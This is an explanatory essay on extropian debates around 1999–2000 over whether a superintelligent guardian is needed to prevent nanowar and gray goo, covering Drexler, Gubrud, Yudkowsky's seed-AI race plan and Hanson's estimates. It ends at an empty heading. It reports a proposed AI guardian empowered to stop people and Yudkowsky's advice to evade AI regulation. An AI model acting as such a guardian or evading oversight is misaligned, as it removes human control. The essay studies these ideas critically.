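# Does safe biotechnology and nanotechnology require a superhuman intelligence, or is gradual human oversight enough?

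## The question, the two technologies and the extropians

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things in which tiny machines would join molecules one by one in chosen places. Around 2000, some extropians, members of a futurist movement based mostly on an internet mailing list, argued that this technology would destroy humanity unless a smarter-than-human intelligence arrived first to prevent it. Others on the list, and many people outside it, thought that guidelines, safer designs and ordinary institutions could keep the technology under control as it developed. The disagreement extends to biotechnology, which already exists, so there is a record of how human institutions have handled it.

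### Assemblers, and why copying gives speed

The idea reached a wide public through *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. He divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, which runs from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in huge numbers at once, while molecular technology would handle them individually. Living cells already do something like this. The ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins, links amino acids in the order set by a strand of RNA. Drexler took the ribosome as proof that programmable molecular machines are possible, and he expected engineers to make better ones.

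He expected them to do it in stages. Biochemists would learn to design new proteins and use them as parts of simple machines. Because protein fails when dried, chilled or heated, these machines would build successors out of tougher materials. The final stage would be the assembler, a molecular machine that would hold a workpiece, bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and bond it there, adding a few atoms at a time under a program's control. Drexler thought assemblers could make nearly any stable structure, including more assemblers. A heading in his book calls them universal, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of self-copying devices, quotes his statement that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

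A machine that places atoms one by one is far too slow to make anything a person could hold. At a million atoms per second, Drexler's working figure, a single assembler would need more than a billion years to put together one gram of carbon. He proposed letting assemblers copy themselves. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he estimated that a self-copying system, including its arms and a small computer to direct them, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, that system would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium needs under good conditions.

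Because every copy makes copies too, the number of machines doubles every thousand seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or roughly 69 billion, after ten hours. If only the original machine worked, it would make thirty-six copies in that time. The 69 billion machines, if made of carbon, would together weigh about a milligram, and about eight more hours of doubling would bring that to a metric ton. The doubling continues only while the machines have raw material and energy and can get rid of their heat, so a great deal depends on whether they could meet those conditions outside a prepared vat of chemicals.

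Drexler later dropped the free-floating copier. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he wrote that further study had shown it to be needlessly complex and inefficient (Drexler, 2006). He described "nanofactories" instead, machines of desktop size or larger that would turn simple chemicals into finished goods. He estimated that a ten-kilogram factory would produce ten kilograms of products in hours or less. This design removes the machine that might wander off, but production would still be fast. A factory that makes its own weight in goods within hours could presumably make most of another factory, and ten rounds of doubling would give its owner about a thousand.

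### What molecular nanotechnology is not

The word "nanotechnology" now mostly refers to something other than what Drexler proposed. In his 2006 account, researchers who already worked on small particles, thin coatings and fine fibers found that interest in their work multiplied when they adopted the new name. In 2001, he wrote, the United States launched a multibillion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative, whose organizers kept his proposal off the agenda. Bostrom (2005) likewise observed in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that little of the billions then going into the field fitted Drexler's vision. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, Drexler switched to the term "atomically precise manufacturing" in a later book. Nanomaterials such as coatings can be harmful, as other chemicals can, but they hardly enter the dispute because they do not build anything or make copies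 of themselves.

Biotechnology is fully part of the question. Drexler counted it as the first step toward assemblers, and in 1986 he could already point to bacteria that made human insulin for the drug company Eli Lilly. Genetic engineers use machinery that evolution supplied, and that machinery already does what alarmed people most about nanotechnology, which is to copy itself in the open. According to Drexler, a sensibly designed assembler would run only on specially prepared materials, whereas a virus needs only a host.

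### Accident, misuse and war

Accidents and deliberate misuse call for different remedies, though discussions of these dangers often treat them together. Gray goo is an accident in which self-copying machines spread uncontrollably and consume living matter. Preventing it is mostly a matter of good engineering, such as designing machines that stop working when they leave their feedstock. A small group that wants a dangerous machine will ignore such design rules, so society also needs limits on access, ways to detect attempts, and defenses in case it misses one.

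Another danger is nanowar, the deliberate large-scale military use of molecular nanotechnology. Licensing does little to restrain governments, because they write the safety rules and run many of the laboratories. They might be restrained by agreements that each side can verify, by deterrence, or by a defense strong enough to make attack pointless. The dangers of biotechnology divide in the same way, into laboratory leaks, attacks by a few people, and state weapons programs.

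The extropians' exchanges show why the distinction matters. In January 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young member of the list who had made the creation of superhuman AI his life's work, predicted in a post called *Major Technologies* that naive researchers would release their findings and that "someone" would then reduce the Earth to gray goo. The phrase refers to an accident, but the event he described sounds more like misuse. Billy Brown (1999) replied the same day or soon after that the people at the Foresight Institute had put a good deal of thought into preventing gray goo. Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology.

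By November, Yudkowsky's worry had shifted to nanowar. In a post to the list, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he was not worried about gray goo at all, since any half-sane designer could avoid it. Reading histories of the two world wars had convinced him that states would develop nanotechnological weapons and use them. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for building a self-improving AI, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanowar "far more likely, and far more deadly" than gray goo. Brown's reassurance about careful researchers is a fair answer to the fear of January, but it doesn't address nanowar, because careful researchers can work for a ministry of defense.

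### The Extropy Institute and its distrust of the state

The extropian movement began with the magazine *Extropy*. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, and his friend T. O. Morrow published just 50 copies of the first issue in 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several members. More used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, a metaphor for growth in intelligence, vitality and order. The mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. More later recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students with no money had started the Institute.

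The extropian movement never became large. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute: New Mission Statement and Information*, reported 165 people at that year's conference in San Jose, where Drexler gave the keynote. The mailing list mattered more than the meetings. *The Politics of Transhumanism* notes that most people who called themselves extropians never met another one in person. Bostrom, who took part, thought the best of the online discussions were well ahead of anything in print on the implications of future technology, though he said the quality varied, "putting it mildly". Nanotechnology, life extension and machine intelligence were standing topics, so there were already people ready to argue about the order in which two technologies that did not yet exist should arrive.

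Goertzel wrote that the vast majority of members were also radical libertarians who favored abolishing the state, or nearly so. But More (1997), replying to Nick Bostrom on the list, insisted that the movement's principles did not require libertarianism. He described an imaginary extropian who supported taxes for school vouchers and international government action on global warming. Bostrom had asked whether someone could be an extropian and believe that only a worldwide dictatorship was likely to prevent a nanotechnological disaster from ending life on Earth. More allowed that a person who held this belief and put survival first might support the dictatorship for a time while looking for something better. He doubted that any extropian believed this or that a dictatorship would work, and under normal assumptions his answer was no.

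This outlook narrowed the range of answers that members took seriously. If the danger is extinction, an enforced worldwide ban and an inspectorate with the right to enter any laboratory are obvious options to consider, but they were the ones this group was least inclined to propose. Yudkowsky went further in his plan and advised supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. Without state action as an option, the choice between private caution and a superhuman protector could look starker than it was.

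Such a protector had an obvious appeal for people who wanted protection without a government, but it fit poorly with the movement's principles. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) warned against faith that an external force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", will solve our problems. He recommended voluntary, "piecemeal" reform and thought it sensible to develop powerful technologies cautiously. His position is close to that of Yudkowsky's opponents, except that it gives public authorities a much smaller role.

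### Four answers, and three senses of "needed"

People who accept that the dangers are real have mostly given one of four answers. One is relinquishment, which means giving up research on a technology because it is too dangerous. The computer scientist Bill Joy made the idea famous with a 2000 essay in *Wired* on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots. Relinquishment requires nearly everyone to stop the research and someone to find those who don't.

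Incremental oversight lets research continue and relies on human institutions to adjust rules, safeguards and limits as the technology develops. It can include Drexler's active shields, defensive nanomachines that would work like an immune system, if people control them. Another option is to give those institutions limited AI for particular jobs, such as checking a design or spotting an outbreak early, while people still make the decisions.

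The remaining answer is a guardian, a superintelligence with the power to prevent catastrophic use of other technologies. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in nearly every domain, including science, wisdom and social ability. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

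By this definition, a first-rate inspectorate is not a superintelligence, however much it outperforms its members, so its successes count in favor of incremental oversight. A program that beats every human at one task is not a superintelligence either. The definition concerns only ability, so a superintelligence that only answered questions would not be a guardian, because a guardian must also have the means and the permission to stop people. Yudkowsky recognized this, and the goal of his plan was a greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe".

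"Needed" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that a superintelligence is necessary because every alternative would fail, a claim that one workable alternative would refute. It could also mean only that a superintelligence would help, which is true if it would do even one part of the job better than people can. Someone who firmly believes in human oversight could consistently accept this much weaker claim.

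Judging the claim that superintelligence should come first means comparing the total risk of each order of arrival. The claim could be true even if humanity had a fair chance without a superintelligent guardian, but only if the guardian reduced other risks by more than building it added. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom described both nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of unprecedented opportunities and risks.

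Yudkowsky's plan depended on the order in which the technologies arrived. He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, before military nanotechnology. But he also proposed designing survival stations in space in advance, in case nanotechnology came first. He thereby conceded that some people might survive a nanowar without a guardian AI, at least for a while.

The two technologies may not develop independently of AI, either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists bioweapons and nanotechnology among the dangers that very rapid AI-driven progress could bring. If that is right, building superintelligence first would also speed the arrival of the technologies it was supposed to guard against.

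## The extropian case for building superintelligence before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* to change the future, and he meant its dates as deadlines rather than predictions. "The Singularity" was the extropians' name for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky proposed to bring it about with a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, using each improvement to make the next until it surpassed human intelligence. He defined failure as any event that sterilizes the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System, and he counted a war with billions of deaths as probably "at least a partial failure". By this standard, a war that left a few thousand people alive was far better than one that left nobody, because the survivors' descendants could still build an AI.

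He never set the argument out as a list of premises, but his plan and his posts of 1999 and 2000 support this reconstruction:

1. Someone will develop molecular nanotechnology, and states will make weapons with it and use them.
2. These weapons lack the features that have kept nuclear powers from attacking one another.
3. Defenses against them will come too late or not at all.
4. People can speed up AI much more easily than the other routes to superhuman intelligence, and by enough to overtake nanotechnology.
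5. Almost any superintelligence would be better for humanity than destruction.

If all five are true, the sensible course is to build a seed AI as fast as possible. In October 1999, a list member named Xiaoguang Li posted a similar summary and then raised some doubts about it. Yudkowsky replied to the summary with "So far, so good." The danger he had in mind was nanowar. Biotechnology played little part in the argument, and by late 1999 neither did gray goo.

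### Why he expected the weapons to be used

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, based his expectation of war on a general rule that "Technologies with military potential are *always* used." He gave the example of Zyvex, a private company working on nanotechnology. If Zyvex succeeded, either the United States government would confiscate the technology or the company would have to hide it until it could fight the government and win. He thought the company was unlikely to manage this because it didn't seem to have considered military uses. A government that held the technology might conquer the world with it or keep it secret, and if the secret got out, a rival might launch a preemptive nuclear strike. He wasn't sure how events would unfold, but he expected them to end in a dictatorship or a nanowar.

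In the October exchange he wrote that nobody could suppress nanotechnology or AI indefinitely, because both would keep getting easier until one person could develop either one.

Yudkowsky also did not think the usual libertarian remedy would work. With ordinary violence, he wrote in September 1999, people can keep the means to fight and gang up on anyone who attacks first, but with nanotechnology the first attacker might wipe out all the others. He concluded that whoever got the technology first had a responsibility to stop it from spreading by any means necessary, and he said he would favor Zyvex "immediately conquering the world". When a list member complained about control freaks who wanted a "global surveillance utopia", Yudkowsky replied that he wanted AI, with no nanotechnology and no need for surveillance.

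Yudkowsky gave few details of the war. He admitted in his plan that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, because he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long the software for each would take. He relied on a discussion from the mailing list and two written works, one of them Thomas McCarthy's essay *Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System*. The Institute for Global Futures Research objected in March 2000 that McCarthy kept writing that nanotechnology "will" do things, which would take overwhelming evidence to justify.

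Yudkowsky's rule that states always use their military technologies has the same weakness. Two world wars fought with nearly every available tool do not establish it, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. To keep the rule, he needed to explain why nuclear weapons were an exception.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

He found that reason in the work of Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. In January 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that the only "halfway sane" analysis he had seen was *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud's draft paper for a Foresight Institute conference. Yudkowsky summarized it as arguing that nanotechnology is far more destructive than nuclear weapons, gives less visible warning during development, is better suited to a first strike, and offers larger benefits to whoever uses it. He concluded that mutual assured destruction, in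 which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it afterward, would not work.

Gubrud took two tests of stability from Cold War strategy. An arms race is stable if a country gains nothing by surging ahead, because its rival can match the effort. A crisis is stable if a country gains nothing by mobilizing or attacking first. Nuclear arsenals eventually passed both tests reasonably well, since no one could expect a meaningful victory against hundreds of deliverable warheads. That stability took years to develop. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in 1962, as long-range missiles were cutting warning times to minutes, the Cuban Missile Crisis came within a few accidents or bad decisions of nuclear war. Gubrud expected nanotechnology to bring back that kind of danger in a worse form.

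A nanotechnology arms buildup could give rivals far less warning than the nuclear one did. By Gubrud's count, the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and stockpiles peaked in the mid-1980s at close to 50,000. That buildup took decades, but he estimated that self-copying machines with a doubling time of about fifteen minutes could turn a nation's available materials into finished weapons in as little as a day. A country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind, a disadvantage of sixteen to one. It would catch up once its rival ran short of raw materials and energy, so the lead would be useful only if the leader attacked during that hour or so. The situation is dangerous because both sides would know this.

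But the warning disappears only at that late stage. Gubrud expected the invention of assemblers to require a multibillion-dollar effort by many teams, and he thought it foolish to suppose a small team could do it in the near term. He thought several countries would probably succeed at about the same time, and that their early machines would be slower and need special facilities. Yudkowsky's story of a single company that gets there first fits badly with this part of the paper.

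The advantage of striking first is clearest at sea. During the Cold War, each superpower could count on hitting back after a surprise attack because its missile submarines were hard to find. Gubrud argued that huge numbers of tiny sensors would find them. In a long arms race, the two sides' small weapons would mingle throughout the oceans and in orbit, and an attacker could order all of its machines to strike at the same instant. The victim's warning signal could travel no faster than light. As both swarms grew, the nearest enemies would be closer together, leaving less time to respond. Borders on land would be somewhat safer, because a missile would still take some minutes to reach its target.

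Gubrud also thought nanotechnology would give countries more to gain from a war. Assembler-built machines could dig shelters for a whole population and produce almost any number of interceptors. A country with those defenses might believe it could attack an enemy's nuclear arsenal and survive a strike from the weapons that remained. Countries could also fight over the oceans, Antarctica and space, which would become usable. Meanwhile, home production would replace trade, removing one of the reasons for keeping the peace.

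But he thought a disarming attack would succeed only with a big technological lead, which no country was likely to have. A country that fell behind could build more nuclear weapons, perhaps millions if it had assemblers of its own, and radiation might be especially hard on nanomachines. He wrote that such arsenals "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent", but then doubted that they would. He worried that rivals would fear a decisive lead whether or not anyone had one. His paper supports the claim that nanotechnology would make a great-power war more likely, but not the near-certainty that Yudkowsky took from it when he wrote that the world's destruction was "the logical consequence".

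Gubrud discussed biological weapons in one short passage. He thought a self-spreading germ aimed at particular people was possible, but that it would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose war machine did not depend on people. He was judging war between advanced states and left out small groups that simply want to kill, so the comparison with nuclear weapons is little help in judging the dangers of biotechnology.

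Gubrud proposed a political remedy that combined a treaty against weapons in orbit, continued nuclear disarmament, and mutual monitoring to confirm that no country was preparing a mass buildup. He thought the world would eventually need an integrated security system based on agreed laws. He admitted that this would take unprecedented cooperation and might collapse in a crisis.

He did not count on AI to help. He thought a fully automated military could cause many of the same problems even if assemblers proved unworkable. His worst case was for advanced AI to arrive before molecular manufacturing or at the same time, because the step from the first assembler to full deployment might then be too quick to control. Early assemblers might give the world time to adjust. So the paper that Yudkowsky praised contains a reason to prefer the opposite order, with assemblers arriving before advanced AI.

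### Defense, and the pace of development

Drexler's supporters expected active shields to protect against at least some of these threats, but people on the list disagreed about how well they could work. In January 1999 Yudkowsky accepted that shields might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but said that military machines would win "every single time". In August he predicted that shields against military machines would never be developed. He expected attack machines about three months after nanotechnology arrived, spaceships after six months, shields against gray goo after a year, a working lunar colony after two years, and the copying of a human mind into a computer after four.

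If the timetable were right, attackers would have weapons for nine months before defenders had even the easier kind of shield. But the dates were guesses, and the message gives no reason for the "never". By the end of August, Yudkowsky was attributing the whole idea to naive technophilia. He told the list that many of its members thought they could take "controlled sips from a tidal wave", and complained that they repeated the words "active shields" like a magic cure whenever anyone mentioned military uses.

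Because Yudkowsky had no faith in defense, he took an unusual view of speed. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in January that primitive nanotechnology would lead to destabilizing competition and wars fought with "half-baked weapons", but that if mature nanotechnology appeared all at once, the winner could take over the world without much fuss. By September he was saying that the faster nanotechnology progressed, the less he feared it. Gubrud held nearly the opposite view, because a rapid succession of new weapons leaves diplomats and commanders no time to adapt. They disagreed mainly about whether a fast breakthrough would give one country a decisive lead, which Gubrud doubted.

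Yudkowsky's position strongly undercut the hope of managing the technology gradually, because he thought the war would start during the slow development that would give institutions time to learn.

### The dates and the deadline

In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky described a tool he called CRNS time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". The CRNS date of a technology is the year it would arrive if work continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list arrived first to speed it up. His main figures were 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading (transferring a person's mind to a computer).

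The nanotechnology date began with Drexler, whom *Wired* had quoted in 1995 as predicting 2015. Yudkowsky adjusted for newer work and gave a 95 percent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65 percent chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. (No one had built an assembler by 2020.)

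Simple arithmetic shows how these figures led to Yudkowsky's target. If the whole curve moved two years earlier and very early and very late arrivals were equally likely, nanotechnology had about a 17 percent chance of arriving before 2005 and a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2010. An AI finished in 2020, its unaided date, would almost certainly have been too late. One finished in 2010 would have had about a 50 percent chance of arriving before nanotechnology, and one finished in 2005 would have had more than an 80 percent chance. He set 2010 as the target and called 2005 preferable. He conceded that progress might be slower, but said that nobody could count on having until 2020.

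Uploading was too far behind to catch up, which mattered because some list members wanted humans to become superintelligent themselves before anyone built a superintelligent machine. The 2040 figure had a weak basis. When a list member known as den Otter challenged it, Yudkowsky went back to the Ralph Merkle paper he had thought was its source and found no such date. Merkle had only discussed mapping the brain's wiring. Yudkowsky said he still seemed to recall a 2040 estimate from somewhere.

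The remaining step was to show that people could bring AI forward by ten or fifteen years. Yudkowsky thought a private project would be too slow, so he proposed an open-source design that would first be useful as a tool for finding bugs and writing software. Companies would adopt it for profit, thousands of programmers would improve it, and the resulting industry would grow as fast as the Web had. He also thought AI would be hard to stop, because researchers could work anonymously over encrypted home computers, while surgery to enhance human brains would need a hospital and a laboratory. He estimated that starting would cost around $100,000, with $300,000 to support two programmers for three years, but added that two programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity.

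He also considered slowing nanotechnology down, but told den Otter that he would not lift "the smallest finger" against it. He reasoned that he could influence only the researchers who would listen to him, that they were probably the best people to have the technology, and that any sabotage would invite retaliation against AI researchers.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in July 2000 to carry out the project, made the schedule look easier to meet. Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that an AI industry might be unnecessary, because a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private team to build one with fewer resources. The October 2000 version of the institute's *Introduction to the Singularity* gave a best guess that its AI would become superhuman between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. It also answered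 "Yes", for the institute's own proposed design, to the question of whether superhuman minds would be friendly to humanity.

### Thirty percent, and why he would not be picky

In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", in a message that den Otter quoted in his reply. He thought the most realistic dates were 2020 for a seed AI and some time before 2015 for a nanowar. His most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006, and his earliest for a nanowar was 2003. On the realistic dates the war comes at least five years before the AI, so the 30 percent had to come from cases in which the AI came early or the war came late. He did not say how he arrived at the number.

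It also isn't clear what "making it" covers. In October, replying to Li, he put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity between 10 and 60 percent, and added "I honestly don't know." If the March figure was the chance of reaching a Singularity at all, the two estimates together put humanity's overall chance between 3 and 18 percent. If it already included surviving the Singularity, the chance of reaching one must have been at least 50 percent. He made the estimates seven months apart and may have changed his mind, so neither reading is certain.

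Another list member, Lyle Burkhead, told Yudkowsky that the discussion sounded as out of touch with reality as Scientology. Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1 percent chance of the Earth's destruction, and asked why it couldn't be 10, 70 or 95 percent. He said no "mysterious protective field" guards humanity from its own mistakes. This is a fair answer to anyone who rules out disaster in advance, but it doesn't justify choosing 70 percent over 10.

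Yudkowsky concluded from these odds that he could not be picky about the kind of Singularity he got. Den Otter thought that Yudkowsky overrated nanotechnology, "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underrated the threat from minds beyond human understanding. He argued that a person would be wholly at the mercy of any such mind, so a rational person should delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. Yudkowsky replied that he would rather take his chances on the benevolence of a superintelligence than on "the goo deciding not to eat you". He argued that if AI minds turned out to be hostile, minds of human origin almost certainly would too. Only the first person to become superintelligent would then survive, everyone would try to sabotage everyone else, and no individual's chance of being first could exceed one in a hundred.

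This is a good reply to den Otter, whose plan could save only one person. It is harder to answer Li, who thought it more than 99 percent likely that a superintelligence would find humanity insignificant, perhaps less significant than virus particles are to us. Yudkowsky's range of 10 to 60 percent was a guess in return. In August he had also worried that people might abuse AI, and that any technology able to save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier. He hoped that a seed AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it too quickly for anyone to misuse it. He later reversed himself completely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Aaronson explains that the "it" in the title of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares means sufficiently powerful AI.

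### His decision rule, worked through

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between possible futures "navigation". In his formula, a person multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability under a given action, then adds up the results. The best action is the one with the highest total. A small chance of disaster may therefore matter less than a larger chance that somebody can change.

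His example compares two actions. The first gives a 30 percent probability of nanowar and a 50 percent probability of the Singularity. The second gives 20 percent and 45 percent. He left the actions abstract and did not finish the calculation, but the numbers fit a choice between racing and caution. The remaining probability, of a future with neither a nanowar nor a Singularity, is 20 percent with racing and 35 percent with caution.

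Suppose nanowar is worth 0, the Singularity is worth 1, and a future with neither is worth v, which is between 0 and 1. Racing then has an expected value of 0.50 + 0.20v, and caution has an expected value of 0.45 + 0.35v. Caution is better when v is greater than one third.

| Value of a future with neither (v) | Racing | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 0.30 | 0.560 | 0.555 |
| 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
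| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

The choice therefore depends on v, the value of a future with neither nanotechnological destruction nor superintelligence, which is the future gradualists hope for. Someone who thinks human institutions could keep such a world safe and prosperous will set v high and choose caution. Yudkowsky did not think such a world could last. In his reply to den Otter, he put the chance of it "as close to zero as makes no difference", and in the plan he wrote that life as we know it ends when we either blow ourselves up or invent better minds.

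On that view, a future with neither is only a postponement, and v is the chance that things will go well later. His estimate from March can serve as a rough stand-in for v. If v is 0.30, racing barely comes out ahead, 0.560 to 0.555, and since he said "probably less", the true gap might be somewhat wider. For close calls, Yudkowsky wrote that when the advice is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, navigation is the wrong skill for making the decision.

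The example also assigns the Singularity a value of 1, although he thought humanity had at most a 60 percent chance of surviving one. If its value is only 0.6, caution is better whenever v exceeds 0.2, and if its value is 0.1, whenever v exceeds about 0.03. He could answer that people who wait will face the same dangerous superintelligence later, which would lower v in the same proportion and leave the original comparison unchanged. That answer works only if people learn nothing in the extra time about how to build a safe one.

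### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky thought the deadline might be closer to 2005 than to 2020, so he planned for losing the race. He wanted survival stations designed in advance that could sustain life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a viable culture, exist before military nanotechnology did, and lie out of the line of fire. When den Otter suggested a Mars colony, Yudkowsky called it effectively impossible and ludicrously expensive, and said that even a station in orbit probably wasn't practical in the time left. Gubrud was equally skeptical about escape, since a war might well reach the settlers first.

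Some of the other plans involved improving people. Nanodevices attached to neurons might produce someone clever enough to write a seed AI or handle the crisis. But medical devices that work inside the body are much harder to build than weapons that work in the open, so the weapons would probably come first. He also imagined using brain imaging to train people to notice and unlearn their own rationalizations, in the hope that a desperate government might hand power to people who were hard to corrupt. He rated that "a fringe probability".

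He saw a major possibility that the invention of nanotechnology, or even the prospect of it, would set off a nuclear war. He expected humanity to survive, lose ten to fifty years, and then face the same race again. He thought the useful preparation was to store knowledge of AI and computing where it would survive the war, perhaps in Australia. In January 1999 he had already guessed that the resources for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet.

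His preferred fallback was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and run it on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. His model was Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess by examining, as he recalled, two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. If a crude program with enough computing power could improve itself to the human level, the dangerous interval would last only from the first assembler to the first nanotechnology-built computer, or slightly longer.

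In March 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) wished a list member luck in preventing a full-scale nanowar but warned that the task was hopeless in the long run. He asked people to hold off nanowar for at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, speed up those computers as much as possible, and get them to a few AI researchers, himself included. He hoped the computers would stay unregulated but would settle for "four or five licenses". This, he said, would reduce the problem to "manageable proportions". His advice depended on people preventing a nanowar for two years by ordinary political means.

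## How fast nanotechnology was expected to arrive, and how it has

The extropian case for racing to build a superintelligence depended on nanotechnology arriving too suddenly for anyone to react. If decades separated the first crude machines from the first dangerous ones, governments would have time to agree on limits and build defenses, and there would be much less reason to race. In July 2000, members of the extropian mailing list argued for several days about whether nanotechnology would arrive suddenly.

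### Manipulators without a planner

Dan Fabulich (2000), in *No nanotech before AI*, compared nanotechnology with ordinary construction. Builders already had cranes, welding equipment and computer-controlled arms, but robots couldn't build a skyscraper on their own from blueprints and a pile of metal and concrete, and they couldn't build other robots. Drexler had described assemblers making a rocket engine out of raw carbon, but Fabulich saw no reason to expect that kind of automation with molecules while engineers couldn't manage it with girders. He had once believed that the first computer-controlled assembler would set off a huge market in designs, but he now thought it would leave engineers in "exactly the same place we are now with conventional robots and buildings".

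He doubted that money would solve the problem quickly. A box that could take apart any object and copy it would be worth a fortune, so investors might race to fund the first one. But the box could also copy itself, and he couldn't see how the investors would get their money back. Even with more funding, he thought the problem might remain unsolved at the end of the century and that partial solutions would arrive at the pace of robotics, "unstoppably, but gradually".

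The one shortcut Fabulich allowed was an AI smarter than people. If useful nanotechnology needs AI to do the designing, it cannot arrive first, and nobody has to rush to build an AI before it does. Fabulich was mainly addressing list members who hoped to upload themselves before anyone built an AI, but his argument damages Yudkowsky's plan at least as much. On Fabulich's account, a superhuman AI would give people the dangerous technology they had lacked. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI would then be there to guard against it, but he could no longer argue that AI had to be built before nanotechnology arrived.

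John Clark, another list member, thought the comparison with buildings was unfair. Years earlier he had listed six reasons why joining atoms should take less intelligence than working on an assembly line. Atoms are cheap, come in only about twenty useful kinds, cannot be scratched or broken, and are exactly alike within each kind. A rod can be 27 or 28 atoms long but never 27.56, and atoms fit together in only a few ways, like Lego blocks. Fabulich answered that Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems*, is full of levers, struts, bearings and rivets, because engineers find it easier to calculate with large parts than with single atoms. He added that those parts can break, and that if uniform parts were the main requirement, robots would already be putting up building frames from beams matched to within one percent.

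Clark's best evidence was biology, since a bacterium builds another bacterium without a brain. But evolution took a very long time to produce the instructions the bacterium follows. Biology therefore supports Clark on assembly and Fabulich on design, and Fabulich's argument for gradual change required only that design be difficult.

### What free factories would be worth

A list member had suggested that the first company with an assembler, perhaps Zyvex, could dominate the whole economy. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied with a short estimate based on national income and repeated it in Fabulich's thread the next day.

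Manufacturing made up about 17 percent of the US economy, and perhaps 20 percent of all income went to physical capital such as machines and buildings. Multiplying these shares puts manufacturing's physical capital at 3.4 percent of income, which Hanson stated as about 3.5 percent. He concluded that if nanotechnology suddenly made all of that capital free, the gain would equal one year's economic growth. He thought that making labor cheaper in every industry, as AI or uploading might, would matter far more.

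The estimate assumes that physical capital earns the same share in manufacturing as elsewhere, although a steel mill uses more equipment per worker than a law office. Hanson used a different breakdown in *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003), with manufacturing at 15 percent of the cost of most consumer goods and physical capital at about a third of that. Physical capital is then about 5 percent of the cost, so the conclusion hardly changes.

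Clark objected to the 17 percent figure. He argued that nanotechnology would also take over farming, construction, most transport and much repair work, because people would replace broken things instead of calling a mechanic. Hanson replied that Clark's version would apparently cook dinner and cut hair too, and compared believing in it to asking for Santa. The next day Hanson granted Clark a factory that could largely reproduce itself, including simple computers and machine tools, but still did not think it would amount to Santa. He did not think an owner could throw "nanodust" at a bridge design and tell it where to build, because he thought assembly and construction take intelligence, as design does.

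The estimate's conclusion holds even if much of Clark's objection is right. Doubling the affected share of the economy to 34 percent gives a gain of 6.8 percent, or about two years' growth. Removing the cost of factory labor as well as equipment could bring the gain close to the full 17 percent, or about five years' growth, which would be a boom but would not end the existing economy.

A more serious weakness is that Hanson counted savings on things people already bought but left out products that nobody could make before. Chris Phoenix (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, pointed out that technologies improve at different speeds. Computers took off after the invention of the transistor and could not have done so with vacuum tubes, so the average pace of manufacturing may be a poor guide to what follows a breakthrough.

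In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson later examined which assumptions would give someone a sudden, decisive lead. He started with factories that could place some atoms precisely, then added, one at a time, general-purpose plants, small plants in or near homes, and plants so cheap that they usually sat idle. None of these gave anyone such a lead. That required a plant able to copy itself in much less than a year. The first commercial or military power to build one could gain a large and destabilizing advantage, depending on how fast the plant copied itself, how far ahead its owner was, and whether designs were ready for it to make. Hanson considered this scenario less likely than the milder ones.

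### Yudkowsky's concession

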